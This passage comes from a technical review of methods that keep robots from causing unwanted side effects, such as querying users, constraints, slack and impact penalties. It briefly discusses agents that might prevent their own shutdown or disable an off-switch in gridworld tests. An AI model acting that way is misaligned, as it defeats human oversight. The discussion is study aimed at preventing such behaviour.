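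The rule still has a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. A low mismatch can mean that the robot learned a lot, or that the answers only confirmed its earlier predictions. The robot starts by predicting that everything is harmless, so a user who approves every action leaves no mismatch, and approval gets the best possible score. Anand and Saisubramanian avoid this problem when choosing states by comparing the answers with the old predictions, because the new ones would not show where the robot had been wrong. The same comparison might also work for choosing the format.

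### How it did in simulation

Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method on four simulated tasks:

- In **navigation**, a robot crosses a city. Driving over grass is mildly harmful, and driving over wet grass is severely harmful.
- In **vase**, a robot crosses a room where breaking a vase is mild on carpet and severe on hard floor. Its moves go as intended 80% of the time.
- In **push**, a robot pushes a box past hazard zones. It can avoid all harm by first wrapping the box.
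- In **Freeway**, an Atari game, a chicken crosses a road with ten cars. The feedback came from recordings of people playing, including where they looked.

The robot could not avoid all harm in the first two tasks. Across all four tasks, adaptive selection did at least as well as the alternatives, which included always using the least demanding format, always using the format the user was most likely to answer, and asking about random states.

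Avoiding harm raised the average cost of finishing the vase task from 36 to 63, and of the navigation task from 36 to 49. Most of this increase was probably unavoidable, because a robot that knew the true penalties from the start had costs of 54 and 51. But the increase does not fit well with the paper's claim that the method does not substantially affect task performance.

The tests of fixed pairs of formats are more useful to a designer. Corrections alone reduced harm with few responses. Rankings and plain approval were weak alone but did much better when combined with corrections. The best order depended on the task. In the push task, asking for demonstrations before corrections led to less harm when the robot could ask for only a few responses, while in the vase task demonstrations worked better after corrections. A designer would struggle to predict this, which is the main argument for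 letting the robot choose the format as it goes.

These were small problems, though. In each of the first three tasks, the robot trained on only the two or three features that determined the harm. In the vase task, those features allow just three kinds of square. A robot that already knew which features mattered could have asked just two questions, "How bad is it if I break a vase on the carpet?" and "How bad is it if I break one on the hard floor?" Adaptive selection should be more valuable when harm depends on many features in combination, but these experiments provide little evidence about that case.

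The simulated users were also unusually good at answering. The method assumes that feedback, when it comes, is immediate and accurate, and that the robot already knows how likely the user is to respond in each format. If a user made random mistakes, the classifier would have trouble fitting them, which would at least leave a mismatch. But a user who said "fine" to everything would be consistently wrong, and the method would favor the format that let her do it.

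### What real people do

Anand and Saisubramanian cite a 2021 study by Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein, *Understanding User Attitudes Towards Negative Side Effects of AI Systems*, as evidence that users are generally willing to give feedback in more than one format. Saisubramanian and colleagues' 2022 paper draws on the same study for the finding that users are generally willing to make small changes to their surroundings to reduce side effects. The switch robot could therefore also ask the user to roll up the carpet. If she does, it can take the 5-step route and she no longer has to decide how much dirt she can tolerate.

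Willing users can still give poor feedback, and the robot's behaviour may be part of the reason. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it tried to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm towards the right hole at any time. Without correction, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts for half the participants and 25% for the other half. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them, but it followed a fixed script.

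People corrected the weaker robot later. When the arm moved directly or in an easily readable way, they stepped in with about 4% of its path left, compared with about 15% for the more capable robot. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a capable robot and give a weak one the benefit of the doubt. Waiting did little harm in this task, because a shape only counts as misplaced once the robot puts it down. But on a 5-step walk across a carpet, a correction with 15% of the path left would come during the last step.

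Wang and colleagues also report that people failed to correct 11% of the weaker robot's errors and only 3% of the capable robot's. These numbers are inconsistent with others in the paper. Without correction, the weaker robot would have failed 48 times and succeeded 16 times per person. If people missed 11% of those failures, or about five, then about a quarter of the attempts they left alone would have been failures, but the paper reports 4%. For the capable robot, the share should be about 1%, but the paper reports 7%.

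The results are all consistent if the two measures were swapped. People would then have missed more of the capable robot's errors (7%) than the weaker one's (4%), as the researchers originally predicted. Until someone checks the data, a designer should not assume that people watch a capable robot more closely. The finding that people needlessly corrected the capable robot more often, 10% against 2%, may also need checking.

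How easily people could read the arm's motion had no significant effect on how accurately they judged whether it needed correcting. This is mildly surprising because readable motion is supposed to reveal the goal early. With only ten people in each condition, the study could have missed a modest effect.

A robot's looks may also affect the feedback people give it, though the evidence is weak. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a robot that tried to pick up a soft toy and put it in place. The robot had one of two faces on a screen, and people rated the face with larger, lower eyes as clearly cuter. They gave the cuter robot 2.65 positive responses for every negative one, and the other robot 1.71, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.061).

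The general tendency to praise robots is better established. Eggers and colleagues cite an experiment by Knox and Stone in which 17% of participants kept giving positive feedback to a program that was playing Tetris terribly. To correct for this, Eggers and colleagues flip some of a person's positive responses to negative when she seems too generous. Their program judges her generosity by comparing her responses with a score from the environment. A robot asking about side effects has no such score, because it is still trying to find out what the user minds.

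None of this shows that people also give permission more freely to a robot with big eyes, since praising a robot's work is different from letting it move a box. This is worth testing, because a mistaken "yes" would undermine any guarantee that relies on the person's answer.

### Signs of a bad question

Sometimes the user can't picture the effect. The robot's model has two values for the carpet, clean and dirty, but "dirty" could mean a little dust or a trail of mud, and permission for a little dust would not cover the mud. In their survey of side effects, Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that the robot's model may not match the person's, and say that finding representations people can interpret is largely an open problem. If the user asks "How dirty?" or can't point to where the marks would be, the robot should show her a picture or describe the worst result that its model counts as dirty.

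A user may also answer by habit. A run of instant yeses could come from an easy-going person or from someone who has stopped listening, and software agents that keep asking for approval run the same risk. The robot can check whether the user is listening by adding a question whose answer is almost certainly no, such as whether it may knock over the computer. It should also word its questions neutrally. Cakmak and Thomaz noticed that people add "right?" to a question when they strongly expect a yes, so a robot that says "I can move this box, right?" signals the answer it expects and can encourage habitual agreement.

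The robot can also ask the same question in reverse. "May the carpet get dirty?" and "Does the carpet have to stay clean?" should get opposite answers. If the person says yes to both, the robot should continue to treat whether the carpet may get dirty as unknown.

However, a changed answer isn't always a mistake. The user might refuse when the robot asks whether it may open door 2, then agree when it explains that this would save four steps. She may have understood both questions and think the door should be opened only when there is a benefit like this. In that case, the original question was at fault because it left out something she needed to know.

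Each of these checks uses up some of the user's patience, which the robot was trying to save, so it can limit them to the permissions its chosen route depends on. If the user says it may affect the carpet, the robot might ask again in different words before it sets off. If she refuses permission, it can accept her answer without checking.

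## Turning answers into constraints and checking the policy before it runs

Suppose the user has told the switch robot that it may open door 2 but must keep the carpet clean, and the robot has not asked her about the boxes. Zhang and colleagues simply add door 2 to the free set and the carpet to the locked set, and the robot solves its linear program again. It then walks around the boxes in 8 steps. The user's refusal is a hard constraint, so the robot will not dirty the carpet no matter how many steps that would save.

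Hard constraints work well when the user gives plain answers and the robot moves exactly as planned. They are harder to use when the robot's movements are unreliable, when the user attaches a condition to her "yes", or when every route has a side effect she minds.

### Limits on the chance of harm

Suppose the robot has a 5% chance of bumping box 1 out of place as it walks around the boxes. The hard constraint then forbids that route, and the robot takes the 12-step detour. If the user would accept a small risk, a designer can replace the ban with a limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting the occupancy of unsafe states, but this figure also depends on how long the box stays out of place. To limit the chance itself, the program can count only the moment when the box moves:

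```
Σ x(s,a) T(s′ | s,a)  ≤  0.02

summed over every state s in which box 1 has not moved,
every action a, and every state s′ in which it has
```

With γ at 1, this sum is the expected number of times that box 1 goes from unmoved to moved. If that can happen only once, the sum equals the probability that it happens. If the robot can put the box back and bump it again, the sum may be larger, so the limit may be stricter than necessary.

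Under a 2% limit, the robot takes the 8-step route 40% of the time and the detour 60%, which brings the risk to exactly 2% and the average trip to 10.4 steps. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that some constrained problems have only random optimal policies, whereas a robot that only maximises a reward always has an optimal policy that isn't random. A penalty therefore can't reproduce the 2% limit. If the penalty for bumping the box is equivalent to fewer than 80 steps, the robot always takes the shorter route, and if it is higher, the robot always takes the detour. A designer can rule out random policies, which here means choosing the detour, but the optimisation problem is then harder to solve.

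The limit also covers only one run. If a robot has a 2% chance of moving the box on each run, it has an 87% chance of moving it at least once in 100 runs.

### Permissions with conditions

The user might also say, "Yes, if you shut it again." Zhang and colleagues call such a door revertible: the robot may change it during the run but must restore it by the end. The program then forbids only ending the run with door 2 open. The route around the boxes takes 9 steps instead of 8. This constraint is stricter than the *restore* condition in Weld and Etzioni's planner, which the goal could override. If door 2 might jam open, the robot is not allowed to open it at all.

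Conditions require more planning. If each feature can be free, revertible or locked, instead of just free or locked, four relevant features have 81 combinations of answers rather than 16.

The condition has to match what the user is worried about. If she wants the door shut because of a cat, a door open for only a few steps may still let the cat out. She may mean that doors 1 and 2 must never be open together. The program can forbid every state in which both are open, and the robot would then shut door 1 behind it before opening door 2.

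### Forbidden until allowed, or allowed until reported

Hard constraints, risk limits and conditional permissions can all keep the conservative assumption that anything the user hasn't mentioned is forbidden. Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022) start from the opposite assumption. Their robot knows nothing about side effects at first and plans only for its task, so in the office it would cross the carpet. It then collects feedback and learns a penalty for the harm people report.

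If the user doesn't mention something, forbidding it may waste steps, and allowing it may cause damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues limit their method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. Their default is defensible within that limit, but not for a box that may hold something fragile.

A fair complaint about the conservative approach is that when every route does some harm, a robot with hard constraints stops and reports that it cannot finish. Often the user would rather have it finish the job and do as little harm as it can.

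### Minimising harm within a stated slack

Saisubramanian and colleagues put the task first and harm second, but let the robot give up some performance on the task to reduce harm. The amount it may give up is the slack, written δ. The method has three steps:

1. The robot collects penalties for particular actions in particular situations, from a person or by exploring in a simulator.
2. It trains a model on this data to predict the penalty in situations it has no feedback about. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
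3. It plans again, and looks for the least harmful policy whose task cost is within δ of the best.

To see how slack works in the office, suppose the user rates a dirty carpet as 10, a moved box as 5 and an open door 2 as 1. If the robot has to settle on a single route, its choice depends on the slack as follows:

| Slack in steps | Route | Steps | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | across the carpet | 5 | 10 |
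| 1 or 2 | past box 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 to 6 | around the boxes | 8 | 1 |
| 7 or more | long detour | 12 | 0 |

Unlike a hard constraint, which limits harm however long the task takes, slack limits only the extra time the robot may spend avoiding harm. With a slack of 2, every route the robot may take either dirties the carpet or moves a box, so it will do one or the other even if the user strongly objects to both.

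Slack is easier to choose than the weight in an ordinary penalty, because the user can state it in steps or minutes and doesn't have to say how many steps a clean carpet is worth. The robot can also calculate how much slack it needs to avoid harm altogether. It finds its best plan, then its best plan without any harmful actions, and subtracts the length of the first from the length of the second. In the office this gives 12 − 5 = 7 steps.

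Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that this figure can be wasteful. Here the last four steps of slack only prevent a door from being left open, which the user hardly minds. The researchers suggest showing her the results for several values of slack, which a table like the one above would do.

To enforce the slack, they restrict what the robot may do at each step:

```
allowed actions in s  =  { a :  max Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a)  ≤  (1 − γ) δ }
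```

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the task value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then doing as well as possible on the task. The factor (1 − γ) divides the slack among the steps, so a robot that gives up the full allowance at every step of an endless run loses (1 − γ)δ × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ in total.

But real errands end, which causes a problem the paper doesn't mention. Over *n* steps the robot can give up at most (1 − γⁿ)δ. With γ at 0.95, the value in the experiments, a 6-step route can use only 26% of the slack. So if δ is exactly the slack needed to avoid all harm, the rule for each step prevents the robot from taking the harmless route. The experiments did remove much of the harm, so the code may apply the slack differently. A designer can avoid the problem by limiting the policy's total cost instead of the loss at each step. This gives another linear program, although its solution may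 again involve a coin toss.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on simulated box-pushing and driving tasks, using five layouts of each on 15-by-15 grids. The penalty was 5 for mild harm and 10 for severe harm. Where the robot could avoid all harm, 500 labels on randomly chosen actions reduced the penalty considerably. They then gave the robot between 40% and 100% of the calculated slack. More slack generally reduced harm and changed the cost of the task little. Where harm was unavoidable, the calculation gives infinite slack, so they used 15% of the task's expected cost instead. Avoiding harm in the other layouts had typically required no more than that.

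The researchers also compared slack with a weighted sum of reward and penalty. The weighted sum did poorly with penalties learned from random questions, but with the true penalties it sometimes did about as well as a robot that knew all the harms in advance. This suggests that weighted sums are sensitive to errors in what the robot has learned, though the researchers had to adapt the method to their setting.

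Five hundred labels would be a lot to ask of one user. The slack doesn't depend on them, so a robot could instead combine it with a few severity ratings for whole features, as in the office table.

### Changing the room instead of the plan

If the long detour is unavailable and the user has locked both the carpet and door 2, no policy is acceptable, and slack can only find the least bad one. For such cases Saisubramanian and colleagues propose environment shaping, in which a person makes small changes to the surroundings:

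1. The robot plans for its task and shows the person a few sample runs.
2. She estimates the harm. If it is within her tolerance, they stop.
3. Otherwise she picks the change with the highest utility, which is the drop in penalty minus the cost of making the change.
4. The robot plans again for the changed room. If it can't reach the goal within its slack, she drops that change.
5. They repeat this until the harm is tolerable, the options run out or no change is worth its cost, and keep the best version of the room they found.

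The user could lay a protective sheet over the office carpet so that the robot can take its 5-step route without dirtying it. If the dirty carpet has a penalty of 10 and fetching a sheet has a penalty of 2 for her, the change has a utility of 8. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this kind of change policy-preserving, because the robot's plan stays the same.

If the person judges the harm correctly, shaping never increases it, but may not reduce it to a level the person can tolerate. In the box-pushing simulation, a program standing in for the person chose from 24 possible changes and needed at most five sample runs to find one that avoided the side effects. In the driving simulation, the program could fill potholes or lower the speed limit. After ten sample runs, it could eliminate the harm if it considered every option, but only reduced the harm when it used a shortlist of four.

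Shaping also did better than learning from feedback, but the box-pushing comparison favoured shaping because the robot had no slack there and had to ignore any feedback that would have lengthened its path. It is unclear how well real users would do the program's job, since they would have to predict the robot's behaviour from a few runs. A lasting change may also get in the way of other tasks or robots, and the sheet over the carpet might trip somebody.

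### Harm that builds up over a run

A fixed penalty for each step on the carpet treats the first step the same as the fourth, even though one step may leave only a little dust and four leave a visible trail. Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, therefore label whole runs, for example as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful. A recurrent neural network, which reads a run one step at a time and carries information forward, learns to predict the label. The robot then looks for the highest-reward policy that keeps the share of harmful runs below a limit.

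During training, the weight on harm rises while the share of harmful runs is above the limit and falls once the share drops below it. Training also needs a way to identify which steps to change. A simple method makes every action in a harmful run less likely, including the harmless ones. The method Low and colleagues recommend uses a model of the environment to trace the network's prediction back to the steps that influenced it most.

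They tested both versions on two tasks. In one, a robot could spend one time step in a dirty zone without harm, but two or three counted as mild harm and four or more as severe. In the other, a heating system had to keep a server room from staying above 21°C for more than one time step in a row. The target was for 95% of runs to be harmless. The recommended version met it almost always in the first task and in most of the five training runs in the second. The simple version never met it in the first task and failed to settle on a good policy in the second.

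On the box-pushing and driving tasks, where harm depends on single actions, the recommended version also beat the earlier method of Saisubramanian and colleagues. Its average penalty was 0.30 in box-pushing, compared with 0.76 for the earlier method, and 2.97 in driving, compared with 8.24. The difference in driving is uncertain because the results varied so much between runs.

For the history-dependent tasks, the network trained on nearly 200,000 labelled runs. No user would label that many. The researchers could define harm by a simple rule, and a user who can do the same doesn't need the network. The designer can add a feature that counts the robot's steps on the carpet and forbid any state in which the count reaches four. Low and colleagues object that extra features make planning harder, and that designers may not know in advance which ones they need. But one small counter adds little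 to the planning, so learning from whole runs seems worthwhile mainly when people can recognise a bad run but can't say what made it bad.

### What the hard constraint guarantees

The guarantee behind the conservative method is a conditional. A policy that satisfies the program will reach the goal without changing anything the user minds, if:

1. the model correctly predicts what every action does;
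2. the list of features includes everything she minds about;
3. every permission she gave is true, and still true when the robot acts;
4. each permission holds whatever else the robot changes; and
5. only the robot changes the features.

Zhang and colleagues state the fourth premise as an assumption that permissions are independent. This assumption can fail in two ways. If a "yes" about box 1 makes a "yes" about box 2 more likely, the robot may ask a needless question, but it stays safe. If the user would allow door 2 to be open only while door 1 is shut, the robot may do harm. For example, the cat could get out if the user says "yes" to door 2 without remembering that door 1 is already open.

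The fifth premise fails whenever other people use the office. If the user says that box 1 may be moved and a colleague then leaves a laptop on it, the user's permission doesn't cover moving the box with the laptop on top.

A reviewer can check that the policy obeys the constraints without trusting the robot's planner. A short program can list every state that the policy might reach from the initial state and confirm that no forbidden feature has changed in any of them. For the 8-step route with no random outcomes, that means nine states. The check is exact for the model it uses, but the result may be wrong if the model is inaccurate.

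The third premise is easier to put a number on. Suppose each permission has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that a policy with five permissions rests on at least one wrong one is

```
1 − 0.98⁵  =  1 − 0.904  =  9.6%
```

The mistakes may not be independent, for instance if the user said "yes" to everything without listening. The chance that at least one of the five permissions is wrong could then be as low as 2%, if all five are always wrong together, and can't be higher than 5 × 2% = 10%. If repeating each question in different words caught half of the mistakes, the chance for independent mistakes would fall to 4.9%. The robot could also choose a policy that needs fewer permissions, such as the carpet route, which needs one (2% risk), or the route past box 1, which needs two (about 4%).

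The 2% has to be the error rate among permissions, which can be much higher than the error rate among all answers. Suppose a user gives the wrong answer 2% of the time, and only one feature in ten is free to change. Out of 1,000 answers, she correctly permits 98 changes and wrongly permits 18, so about 16% of her permissions are wrong. A reviewer should be most suspicious of a "yes" about something that most people would want left alone.

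### Guarantees from labels and demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot has a correct model and a list of features from the start. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) considers a robot that must learn its task by trial and error without taking an unsafe action, even while it learns. Between runs, it can ask a person whether a particular action is safe in a situation it has already seen.

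The SABRE algorithm starts with a set of candidate rules for what is safe and removes those that conflict with the user's answers. The robot may take an action only if it's safe under every remaining rule. Suppose each candidate rule says that the robot may walk on the carpet up to some distance from the wall. If the user says that three squares is fine and six is not, the robot doesn't need to ask about one or two, but the remaining rules still differ on four and five. The robot stays within three squares, goes to the edge of that area to see what lies beyond, and asks about the fourth square after the run.

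Bennett and colleagues prove that SABRE never takes an unsafe action and very probably ends with a nearly optimal policy. Halving the permitted shortfall from the best policy adds only a fixed amount to their bound on the number of questions, though it at least roughly doubles the number of runs, depending on the learning algorithm. In a small simulated task with five-step runs, the robot took no unsafe actions in 7,000 runs and did about as well as one that ignored safety. It asked questions about roughly 0.2% of the situations and actions it met, or around 70 in total.

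The proof assumes that the robot starts with at least one safe policy, that the person's labels are correct, and that the true rule is among the candidates. Bennett and colleagues call this dependence on the candidates a major limitation. If the user minds about a pale strip near the wall, her "yes" about the third square would lead the robot to cross it. A robot with separate permissions for each patch of carpet doesn't generalize from one patch to another, but it has to ask more questions.

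Demonstrations can also show what is allowed. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes the robot knows what the demonstrator is trying to minimise. If the user wants the shortest walk but goes around the boxes in 8 steps when she could have crossed the carpet in 5, crossing the carpet must break some constraint. The method generates shorter routes like the one across the carpet, treats them as unsafe, and looks for a forbidden region that explains both the demonstrations and the routes not taken. The basic inference fails if the user enjoys the longer walk, though the paper also describes a version for demonstrators who don't choose the best route.

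Lindner and colleagues infer only what is safe, without needing to know what the demonstrator wants. They describe each demonstrated policy by its expected totals, such as steps on the carpet and time with door 2 open. If the true constraints are limits on weighted sums of these totals, any average of safe policies is also safe. Suppose one demonstration takes four steps on the carpet and keeps the door shut, and another avoids the carpet but has the door open for two steps. A policy that averages two steps on the carpet and one with the door open must then be safe.

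The robot's safe set consists of all such averages. With these two demonstrations, it excludes a policy that touches neither the carpet nor the door, because the method doesn't assume that less disturbance is better. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set would be guaranteed safe without more assumptions. More varied demonstrations would enlarge the set. In their gridworld and driving simulations, the learned constraints carried over to new tasks.

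In practice the robot has to estimate the totals from recorded runs, and the number required can be large. Their bound on the number of runs for each demonstrated policy is

```
runs  >  d × log(n k / δ)  /  (2 ε² (1 − γ))
```

Here *d* is the number of features, *n* the number of constraints, *k* the number of demonstrated policies, ε the permitted excess over a limit, and δ the chance of a larger excess. With four features, one constraint, ten policies, γ at 0.9 and δ at 5%, keeping the excess to at most 0.1 requires about 10,600 runs of each policy. Allowing an excess of 0.5 reduces this to about 424.

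### Testing a finished policy

A reviewer may not know how a finished robot learned. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the shortest test that shows whether such a robot shares its user's values. They count a robot as aligned if its policy is optimal under the user's reward function in every state. They prove that a short test exists if the robot acts rationally and its reward is a weighted sum of features that the user's reward is also based on. The tester can ask for the robot's reward weights or which of two runs it prefers.

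In the office, suppose each point in the user's ratings is worth one step. The walk around the boxes then counts as 9 steps in total, and the other routes count as 12 to 15. To check that the robot would choose the right route from the start, she can ask whether it prefers that walk to each of the other four. The robot passes if its penalty for the carpet exceeds its penalty for door 2 by more than 3, its penalty for box 1 is above 2, its penalty for box 2 is above 1, and its penalty for door 2 is below 4. Its numbers don't have to match hers, and the same four questions work for any robot of this kind.

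The test is more useful for a robot with a learned penalty than for one with explicit permissions, because a reviewer can list the states that explicit permissions let a robot reach. The test requires that the robot's answers reflect how it plans. Brown and colleagues show that exact verification is impossible if the reviewer can only ask which action the robot would take.

When a policy has too many reachable states to list, the reviewer can run it in simulation and count violations. Suppose 300 independent runs produce none. If the chance of a violation in each run is *p*, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

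```
(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05     so     p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099
```

The clean record therefore supports only a claim that the rate is below about 1%. A robot that runs the errand ten times a day could still cause a side effect about every ten days. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. Saisubramanian and colleagues averaged their results over 100 trials, and Low and colleagues evaluated their policies on batches of 100 runs. Even if all 100 runs were clean, they would support only a claim that the rate is below about 3%.

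The calculation assumes that the developers fix the number of runs in advance and report the first result. A robot with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-run test, so developers who repeat the whole test up to 14 times have about an even chance of passing at least once.

Simulation also can't reveal a wrong permission. If the user mistakenly said that the carpet could get dirty, the simulator won't count a dirty carpet as a violation, and the policy may pass all 300 runs. The test therefore doesn't reduce the 9.6% chance of relying on a wrong permission.

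### What a reviewer should ask for

Before the robot starts work, a reviewer should ask its developers for:

- every permission that the policy relies on, with the wording of the question, the user's answer and the date. For the 8-step route this is a single entry about door 2. If there are five entries, someone should ask the user about them again in different words.
- a comparison between the model's predictions and what the real robot does, using things nobody minds losing, such as an old carpet and an empty box.
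- a list of the states that the policy can reach, checked by someone who didn't write the planner. If there are too many states, the developers should supply simulation results with the number of runs, the number of violations and the upper limit they support.
- any accepted risk, stated for the robot's expected working life as well as for one run.
- the slack, if the robot uses a learned penalty, along with who chose it and how much harm remains at that value.
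- a demonstration of what the robot does when something changes during a run. If a colleague puts a laptop on box 1, the robot should stop and ask again before it moves the box.

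## Penalising change that nobody was asked about

Under the conservative assumption, the robot needs the user's permission for every feature its route changes. Some researchers have instead taken points off the robot's score for any change it makes, so that it leaves things alone unless a change helps enough with the task. This penalty needs no answers from the user, and it covers harms the designer never thought of, as long as the robot's model includes them.

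Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the robot's score for each step as

```
r(s_t, a_t)  −  β × d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})
```

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s*_{t+1} is the state after the robot's action, and *s′*_{t+1} is the baseline, the state the robot compares it with. The function *d* measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. They prefer a penalty to a constraint because some tasks require damage. A robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, and a large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking them.

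The simplest *d* counts changed features. If the switch robot pays once for each feature it changes, its routes cost the following:

| Penalty per feature | Carpet | Past box 1 | Past box 2 | Around boxes | Detour | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 12 | carpet |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 | carpet |
| 10 | 15 | 26 | 27 | 18 | 12 | detour |

Crossing the carpet takes 7 fewer steps than the detour, so the robot dirties the carpet at any penalty below 7 and takes the detour at any penalty above 7, whether or not the user minds a dirty carpet. The robot never goes around the boxes, whatever the penalty, because that route also changes one feature and is 3 steps longer than crossing the carpet. Yet a user who cares about the carpet but not about door 2 would want the robot to go around the boxes.

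### Measuring change by what the robot can still do

Counting features treats an open door like a ruined carpet. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how much harder the robot has made it to reach other states:

```
R(x; y)      =  max over policies of  E[ γ_r^N ]

d_RR(s; s′)  =  (1/|S|) × Σ_y  max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 )
```

*R*(*x*; *y*) is the reachability of state *y* from state *x*, *N* is the number of steps from *x* to *y*, and E is the average over chance outcomes. With the discount γ_r at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and an unreachable state has 0. With γ_r at 1, *R* is the chance of ever reaching *y*. Relative reachability, *d*_RR, is the average loss of reachability over all |*S*| states, with gains counted as zero.

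Suppose the office robot can shut doors and push boxes back but can't clean carpets. If we count only the 128 combinations of its seven features and set γ_r to 1, dirtying the carpet makes 64 of them unreachable, so *d*_RR is 0.5. Opening a door or moving a box gives a *d*_RR of 0. If the penalty is applied once, the carpet route totals 5 + 0.5β and the route past box 1 totals 6. The robot picks the lower total, so with any β above 2 it pushes box 1 aside, even if the box is full of glass.

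An older measure, unreachability, checks only whether the robot can get back to the baseline state, so any irreversible action gets the maximum penalty, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability does better, but its penalty levels off quickly. If each vase is either intact or broken, breaking *k* of them makes a share 1 − 2^−*k* of the combinations unreachable. That is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten, so once the robot has broken ten, the penalty gives it almost no reason to spare the other ninety.

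Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed in *Conservative Agency*, replaces reaching states with pursuing other goals:

```
Penalty(s, a)  =  Σ_i | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

Scale(s)       =  Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a)    =  R(s, a)  −  λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)
```

*R* is the task reward and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The designer supplies extra reward functions, numbered by *i*, and *Q*_i(*s*, *a*) is the most the robot could expect to earn from the *i*-th one if it took action *a* in state *s*. λ is the weight on the penalty. Suppose three extra functions have *Q* values of 10, 8 and 6 if the robot does nothing, and 4, 8 and 7 if it steps on the carpet. The penalty is the sum of the absolute changes, 6 + 0 + 1 = 7, and the scale is the sum of the values for doing nothing, 24. With λ at 0.67, stepping on the carpet lowers the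 robot's reward by 0.67 × 7/24, or about 0.2.

These functions don't have to describe anything the user wants. Turner and colleagues generate them at random, on the theory that a broken machine makes most goals harder to achieve, including the one the designer failed to write down. Five random functions were enough in their tests.

The penalty counts both gains and losses in the robot's ability to pursue goals. A robot that prevents its own shutdown becomes better able to pursue nearly any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from preventing its shutdown.

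### Choosing the baseline

A penalty also depends on what the robot compares the room with. If the baseline is the starting state, which is the obvious choice, the penalty also covers changes the robot didn't cause, so the robot may try to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues show this fault, called interference, in a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. A robot with this baseline takes the dish off the belt to stop her from eating it, since that would be a change from the starting state.

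The hard constraint in Zhang and colleagues' program uses the same baseline, so it would also cause interference if they didn't assume that only the robot changes features.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot leaves it alone. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the robot earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the robot is penalised while the vase stays intact. The robot therefore rescues the vase, collects its reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to stop the penalty, a second fault called offsetting.

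Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to avoid both faults. At each step the robot compares acting with doing nothing for that step only. It receives one penalty for moving the vase and has no reason to put it back.

The experiments tested these choices in five small gridworlds. The robot had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. Most versions planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model, and the attainable-utility versions used 30 random reward functions.

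| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Same, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Same, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Same, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Same, without a model to plan with | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
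| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The failures of relative reachability probably come from its baseline and from counting only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used their choices for both.

In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, both relative reachability and attainable utility did well with the stepwise baseline on the sushi test, the vase test and a test with a box that could get stuck in a corner. But to set the penalty's weight, β, they tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. A designer with such a measure wouldn't need the penalty. The results show that a good weight exists in these worlds, but not how to find it without that measure.

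The stepwise baseline also misses some delayed effects. If the robot drops a vase from a tall building, then by the time the vase lands, it would break even if the robot did nothing more, so the robot isn't penalised. To catch such effects, the robot uses a model to compare what would happen if it acted now and then did nothing with what would happen if it did nothing at all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) found a problem with this method in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. Suppose a robot on its way to the shop opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot shuts the door again. The robot is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it shuts the door afterwards, so it has no reason to shut it.

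In the office, the robot should shut door 2 behind it but should not turn the switch back on. Both actions would undo something the robot did. The inaction baseline encourages both, and the stepwise baseline encourages neither.

### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper starts from the reason side effects matter, which is that somebody may want to use the room afterwards. The robot earns extra reward for being able to do whatever task comes next:

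```
r_aux(s)    =  β × D(s) × Σ_i F(i) V_i(s)

V_i(s)      =  E[ γ^N_i(s) ]

V_i(s, s′)  =  E[ γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(s′)) ]        (with a baseline)
```

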